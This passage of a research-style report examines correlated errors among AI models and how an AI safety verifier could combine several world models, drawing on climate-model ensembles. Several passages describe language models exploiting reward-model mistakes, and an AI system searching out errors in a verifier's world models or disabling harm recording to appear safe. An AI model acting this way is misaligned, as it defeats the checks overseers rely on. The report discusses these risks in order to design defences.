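- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast 568 events whose outcomes are now known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event catches everyone out, but human forecasters typically show only 0.1 to 0.3.
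- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.65, after steps to stop a few extreme items from dominating. Models from one family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

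Effective numbers are only comparable if they describe errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) treats five models as equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations, but it calculates that number from the models' answers rather than their errors. Five models that all answer correctly would also look dependent by that measure.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof that correlation leaves a floor under the error of a majority vote. If each model is right with probability α, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that decide whether each one errs, the error of an unlimited number of models is

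Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 90% and ρ at 0.4, the floor is 2.1%. That is close to the figure in the hazard example, though here the models need only fail as a majority.

### Can anyone choose models that fail differently?

The evidence that models are becoming more similar is less settled than the evidence that they are already similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared texts that models wrote in 2024 and 2026 and found that different models had grown further apart on many measures, such as word choice, but closer on a standard measure of overall meaning. This doesn't contradict Goel's team, since two models can phrase the same mistake differently, but it suggests that different kinds of similarity don't all follow the same trend.

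Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether similarities in models' answers predict which models fail together. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them in pairs, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Models with fewer common patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high for the most different pairs (0.086) as for the most similar (0.167).

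The effect is modest. The rank correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and the result could be due to chance on six of the ten benchmarks. The correction for chance accounts for tempting wrong answers but does not fully account for differences in question difficulty. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. At present, choosing language models carefully seems able to reduce the errors they share but not eliminate them.

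Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with the original technique, writing many versions of a program from one specification, because language models have made extra versions cheap. If one language model writes them all, varying the method, as Littlewood and Miller advise, probably matters more than the number of versions.

### When something searches for the errors

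The test cases so far have not depended on the models' weaknesses, but a planner choosing among many actions may pick the one whose danger the models miss. Suppose a planner considers 100 hazardous plans that all look attractive, and the three models from the example screen each plan separately. If all three miss the hazard in 0.1% of cases, the chance that at least one hazardous plan gets through is about 10%. If they all miss it in 2% of cases, the chance is about 87%.

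This problem is well known in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from data how its actions change its surroundings and then plans with that model. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A common defence is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to diverge where data are scarce. In 2020 Rahul Kidambi and colleagues used this divergence as a warning in their MOReL method. If any two models' predictions for an action differed by more than a set threshold, the planner treated the result as unknown and assigned it a low reward, so the agent learned to avoid it.

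Such disagreement is useful evidence that the models lack data, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. If no recording shows a glass door, every model trained on the recordings may predict that the robot can drive through one. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations create common-mode failure in systems that combine prediction with action or evaluation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that, in robotics, signals such as model uncertainty describe the model itself and are only indirectly related to task success.

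Reward models have the same weakness. A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train a language model to score well on it, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of reward models would prevent this. The ensemble reduced the exploitation, and it worked better when the reward models' training differed from the first stage onward than when it differed only in the last stage. But it didn't stop the exploitation, because the reward models all shared some errors that the language model could still use to raise its score.

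Later results give little reason to think that using larger and more varied models has solved this problem. Kohli also had the nine judges choose the better of two answers, as a reward model does, and together they were worth 2.0 independent votes. Nobody was optimising against the judges in that test, so it shows only that they share errors an optimiser could find.

### Climate models that learn from data

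Some climate models now learn from past data how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next, instead of solving physical equations. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) sets a common protocol for them, much as CMIP does for conventional models. Many of these models learn from the same reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather like ERA40.

AI models trained on the same reanalysis should give similar answers wherever the reanalysis determines the answer. This is desirable if the reanalysis is right. If it contains a false trend, for example because a new satellite changed the measurements, each model can learn that trend whatever its design. Comparing the models with the reanalysis would then give better scores to those that reproduce the error.

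Separately built networks have more room to differ in a much warmer climate, which their training data don't contain. Each network's design affects how it extrapolates, so the spread in their results might reveal some of the uncertainty. But they could all underestimate a change that hardly shows in the past few decades. Researchers could look for errors inherited from the data by training one network on two different reanalyses and comparing the results, as CMIP suggested for its faulty ozone files. That test could miss errors common to both reanalyses, which draw on many of the same satellites and weather stations.

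## How could an AI verifier use several world models, and what does the climate record suggest?

Some AI researchers want developers to show that a powerful AI system is safe before it acts, much as engineers certify an aircraft. This requires a model of the world in which the system will act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general approach, and one example it gives is an AI agent that would design interventions to stabilise the climate. The agent's world model would be a climate model, so anyone verifying its plans would face the problems that climate scientists already have with their ensembles.

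### A guarantee relative to a model

The framework has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for instance by requiring that the chance of the monsoon failing stay below 1 in 1,000. The verifier is a procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. Its result may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system works, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

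Suppose the climate agent proposes spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, and the verifier proves that the monsoon survives in one climate model. If that model puts the monsoon rains in the wrong place, the proof is still valid, but the real monsoon may fail. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate their range rather than understate it.

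They also want the model to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is doubt that people can express as probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one model is right, while Knightian uncertainty is doubt for which nobody has trustworthy probabilities. To allow for Knightian uncertainty, the formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions for each situation and action, rather than one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for human behaviour. The model would list the ways a person might act, without assigning them probabilities, and the plan would have to be safe for all of them.

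Doubt about the model weakens a proof of safety. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37%. The proof doesn't provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it, just as climate scientists have to estimate the discrepancy between their models and the real climate.

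Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. ARIA first described the aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme changed course because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so specialised AI systems were no longer the best investment. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to mathematical tools and chosen cybersecurity as its first application. Its goals still include a modelling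 framework that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and run-time checks of whether new observations fit the model.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete sets of rules that a proof needs. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and initial data accurate enough for strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

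Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

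The last reply is the strongest. Even a developer who only tests a system assumes that the tests resemble real use. Explicit assumptions are easier for outsiders to check, which is how someone found the faulty ozone data in CMIP7.

The first reply works only if the stated uncertainty accounts for whatever the model leaves out. Climate models produce a spread of projections, but the observed Pacific trend was outside nearly all of it.

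The second reply does not account for a difference between planning and verifying. A planner's model has to be accurate about the steps that lead to its goal, but a verifier's model has to be accurate about every harmful side effect. Wang and colleagues describe a related gap, in which two situations can be equivalent for predicting a reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

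Dickson's objection is also weaker for narrow tasks. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, an AI system translates software from one programming language to another, and the world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Engineers can write most of that down, but they can't do the same for a warehouse full of people, let alone for the monsoon, so they might want more than one model in those cases.

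### Three rules for combining models

Suppose three world models estimate the chance that a plan causes serious harm at 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.02, and the specification allows at most 0.001.

One rule is to require safety in every model. Under this rule, the verifier rejects the plan because the worst case is 0.02. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes an existing method of this kind, safe policy improvement. A learning agent keeps a set of world models that fit its data, and changes its behaviour only if the change is a certified improvement in all of them. The method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general settings.

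Another rule is to average the estimates, weighting each model by its credibility. With equal weights the average is 0.0067, so the verifier again rejects the plan. But if the evidence supports giving the third model a weight of only 1%, the average falls to 0.0003 and the verifier accepts the plan.

The remaining rule is to halt, or hand over to a person, when the models disagree too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common measure of disagreement, the average squared distance of the models' predictions from their mean. For the three estimates here, the square root of that measure is 0.009, nine times the permitted risk, so a sensible threshold would stop the plan. A milder version, in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the models' predictions only where their uncertainty is low enough. *World Models* (2026) instead describes an agent that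 is rewarded for exploring where its models disagree, because it learns most there, though this may be dangerous outside a simulation.

The table applies the three rules to this case and two others.

| Estimated risk in the three models | Safe in every model | Equal-weight average | Halt on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.02 | reject | reject | halt |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | reject | reject | continue |
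| 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 (real risk 0.02) | accept | accept | continue |

In the second row, the models agree that the plan is dangerous, so a verifier that checks only for disagreement would approve it. The verifier also needs a limit on the predicted risk.

No rule helps in the last row, because the hazard is absent from all three models, like the glass door in the previous section. Delgrange gives a similar example of a delivery robot that is trained in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut. The robot's world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. The verifier could still stop the robot if it kept track of where the data came from and treated rarely visited routes as uncertified, whatever the models predicted.

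Each rule has drawbacks. If 20 independent models each wrongly flag 5% of harmless plans, a verifier that accepts only plans that are safe in all of them rejects 64% of harmless plans. Halting isn't always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup. Averaging gives the right probability if the models' credibilities are right, but these are hard to establish for events that have never happened.

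### A worst case over credible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority. Taking the committee's highest estimate of harm is safe, but it lets the member with the least plausible theory block everything. As a compromise, they take the highest estimate among the members whose theories remain credible.

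Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data come in. The theories are then ranked from most to least probable. A theory counts as credible if

its probability ≥ α × (its probability + the total probability of all theories ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

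true risk of harm ≤ highest risk of harm in any credible theory

and this holds at every moment and for every action. It works because the true theory tends to do well on the data it generated, so it is unlikely ever to drop out of the credible set.

Suppose the three models in the example start with equal probabilities of 1/3, and the data change these to 60%, 39% and 1%. If the user accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α can be just under 0.0167. The third model then drops out and the bound is 0.0001. If the user accepts only a 1% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0033, so the third model stays in and the bound is 0.02.

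A bound of 0.0001 that may fail 5% of the time doesn't keep the overall risk near 0.0001. Keeping the risk that low would require δ to be about as small as the bound, and a theory with a probability of 1 in 30,000 would then still count as credible.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown payoffs, and the game ended in an explosion if a payoff exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible payoff rules, and the true one was always among them. When α was close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, and the safeguard usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing one. At intermediate values, it performed much like a credibility-weighted average. The formula requires an α below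 0.00005 to guarantee the bound with 95% probability in this game, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

The main weakness is the assumption that the true theory is among those considered. For the climate agent, this would mean one of the models matches the real climate exactly, which no climate scientist believes. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the probabilities settle on the theories that fit the data best overall. But a theory can fit ordinary days almost perfectly and still leave out a rare disaster. The authors hope later work can replace complete theories with partial explanations, which might relax the assumption.

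### Lessons from the climate record

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) looks to climate science as an example. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, it recommends using several models to estimate AI's risks to society. It suggests averaging their results with weights based on predictive skill, and says that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions agree. The climate record supports using several models, but it gives reasons for caution about weighting them by skill and about treating their agreement as grounds for confidence. The four lessons below are this report's own inferences from climate to AI verification.

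**Only independent models should count separately.** If the developer in the example adds 27 copies of the first model, the equal-weight average falls from 0.0067 to 0.0008 and the plan passes, although nobody has learned anything new about it. CMIP has the same problem when centres submit many versions of one model. Requiring safety in every model avoids this dilution, but "safe in 30 models" would still sound far more reassuring than it should.

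Independence matters even more if someone multiplies the models' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this could work for an ensemble of models that detects malicious inputs, provided their failures are independent. Language models often make the same mistakes, so developers should measure how often the models fail together before relying on the estimate.

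**Agreement between models should be a necessary check.** A plan that looks dangerous in one credible model deserves investigation, so it makes sense to require the models to agree that a plan is safe. Agreement isn't proof, though, since nearly all climate models agreed on the wrong direction for the Pacific trend. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can be useful if they agree on which intervention is best, even when their estimates of the damage differ. The climate record partly supports this, because models have often predicted the direction of a change better than its size. That is less helpful when a specification sets a numerical limit, because checking the limit depends on the size.

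**An AI verifier could test its world models on outcomes their builders had not seen.** Jackson and colleagues cite the success of skill-based weights in weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their predictions every day. Climate scientists rarely can, and most of the relations that looked significant in CMIP5 were no longer significant in CMIP6. An AI verifier could check its predictions of routine accidents often, as weather forecasters do, but it could rarely check its predictions of catastrophes.

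Developers could record a world model's predictions before each new deployment and have someone else score them. For robots, the scorer could check whether a simulated run ends in the same success or failure as the real one, a measure Wan and colleagues describe. The tests should include unfamiliar conditions, because climate models' skill at simulating the present climate was a poor guide to future warming.

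**A verifier should keep evidence it can use to overrule the ensemble.** The IPCC could override the hot models because it had evidence from past climates and the historical record. A verifier's equivalent might include physical limits, records of past accidents, and sensors that the AI system can't influence. The sensors matter because, as Bengio and colleagues show, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well as long as the recording works properly. An AI system that disabled the recording would look safe under the second theory.

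When the IPCC overruled the hot models, it mainly lowered the top of the projected range, but a verifier that overrules a model and so lowers its estimate of harm may let a dangerous plan through. A developer who wants to release a product also has a motive to discard the model that gives 0.02. A sensible rule would require a written reason for discarding a model and keep that model available for later tests, as CMIP did with the hot models.

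### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI system trained or selected to pass a verifier may in effect search for errors in the verifier's world models, as the previous section described. Climate models don't have this problem. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally risky, and the ensemble's errors in estimating their risk vary from plan to plan with a typical size of one unit. The error averages zero for a plan picked at random, but the plan that looks safest will look about 3.2 units safer than it is. Averaging more models reduces this gap only to the extent that their errors are independent. A record of good predictions on ordinary plans is therefore weaker evidence for a verifier than a similar record is for a climate model.

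The bound proved by Bengio and colleagues holds for every action, so an agent can't find one that violates it just by searching, provided the true theory is in the set and the probabilities are exact. In practice a neural network would have to estimate those probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing an agent from learning loopholes in the estimator as an open problem.

A partial defence, again the author's own suggestion, is to keep at least one world model hidden from the planner and out of its training. The verifier should also limit how often the planner can resubmit a rejected plan, since each rejection reveals something about the hidden model. This fits Wang and colleagues' point that a simulated evaluation is useful as evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

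Another difference is that climate scientists usually report 66% or 90% ranges, while a safety guarantee may concern a chance of 1 in 10,000. Extrapolating from one to the other depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. For example, a normal distribution and one with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) can be scaled to have the same 90% range. The value with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded is then 2.3 times as far from the centre as the edge of that range under the normal distribution, and 9.4 times as far under the other. An ensemble of 30 models can't determine which distribution is right. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A proof can give a tiny probability of failure within a model, but most of the remaining risk may then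 come from the chance that the model is wrong.

Unlike CMIP's organisers, AI developers can choose which models go into an ensemble. A developer could build one warehouse model from physical equations and train two others on different sensors, so that the three are unlikely to miss the same hazards. The developer could also run experiments, such as sending a forklift down the shortcut at a safe distance to see which models predict a collision. Planting known hazards in this way would let the developer measure how often the models fail together. Wan and colleagues describe a complementary test, in which testers deliberately search for cases where a verifier gives the wrong score.

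These advantages are greatest for software and small physical systems, where experiments are cheap and failures can be reversed. Nobody can safely cause a catastrophe to test a model of it. The climate agent would gain the least, because researchers can experiment on climate models but have no second Earth on which to test a geoengineering plan.
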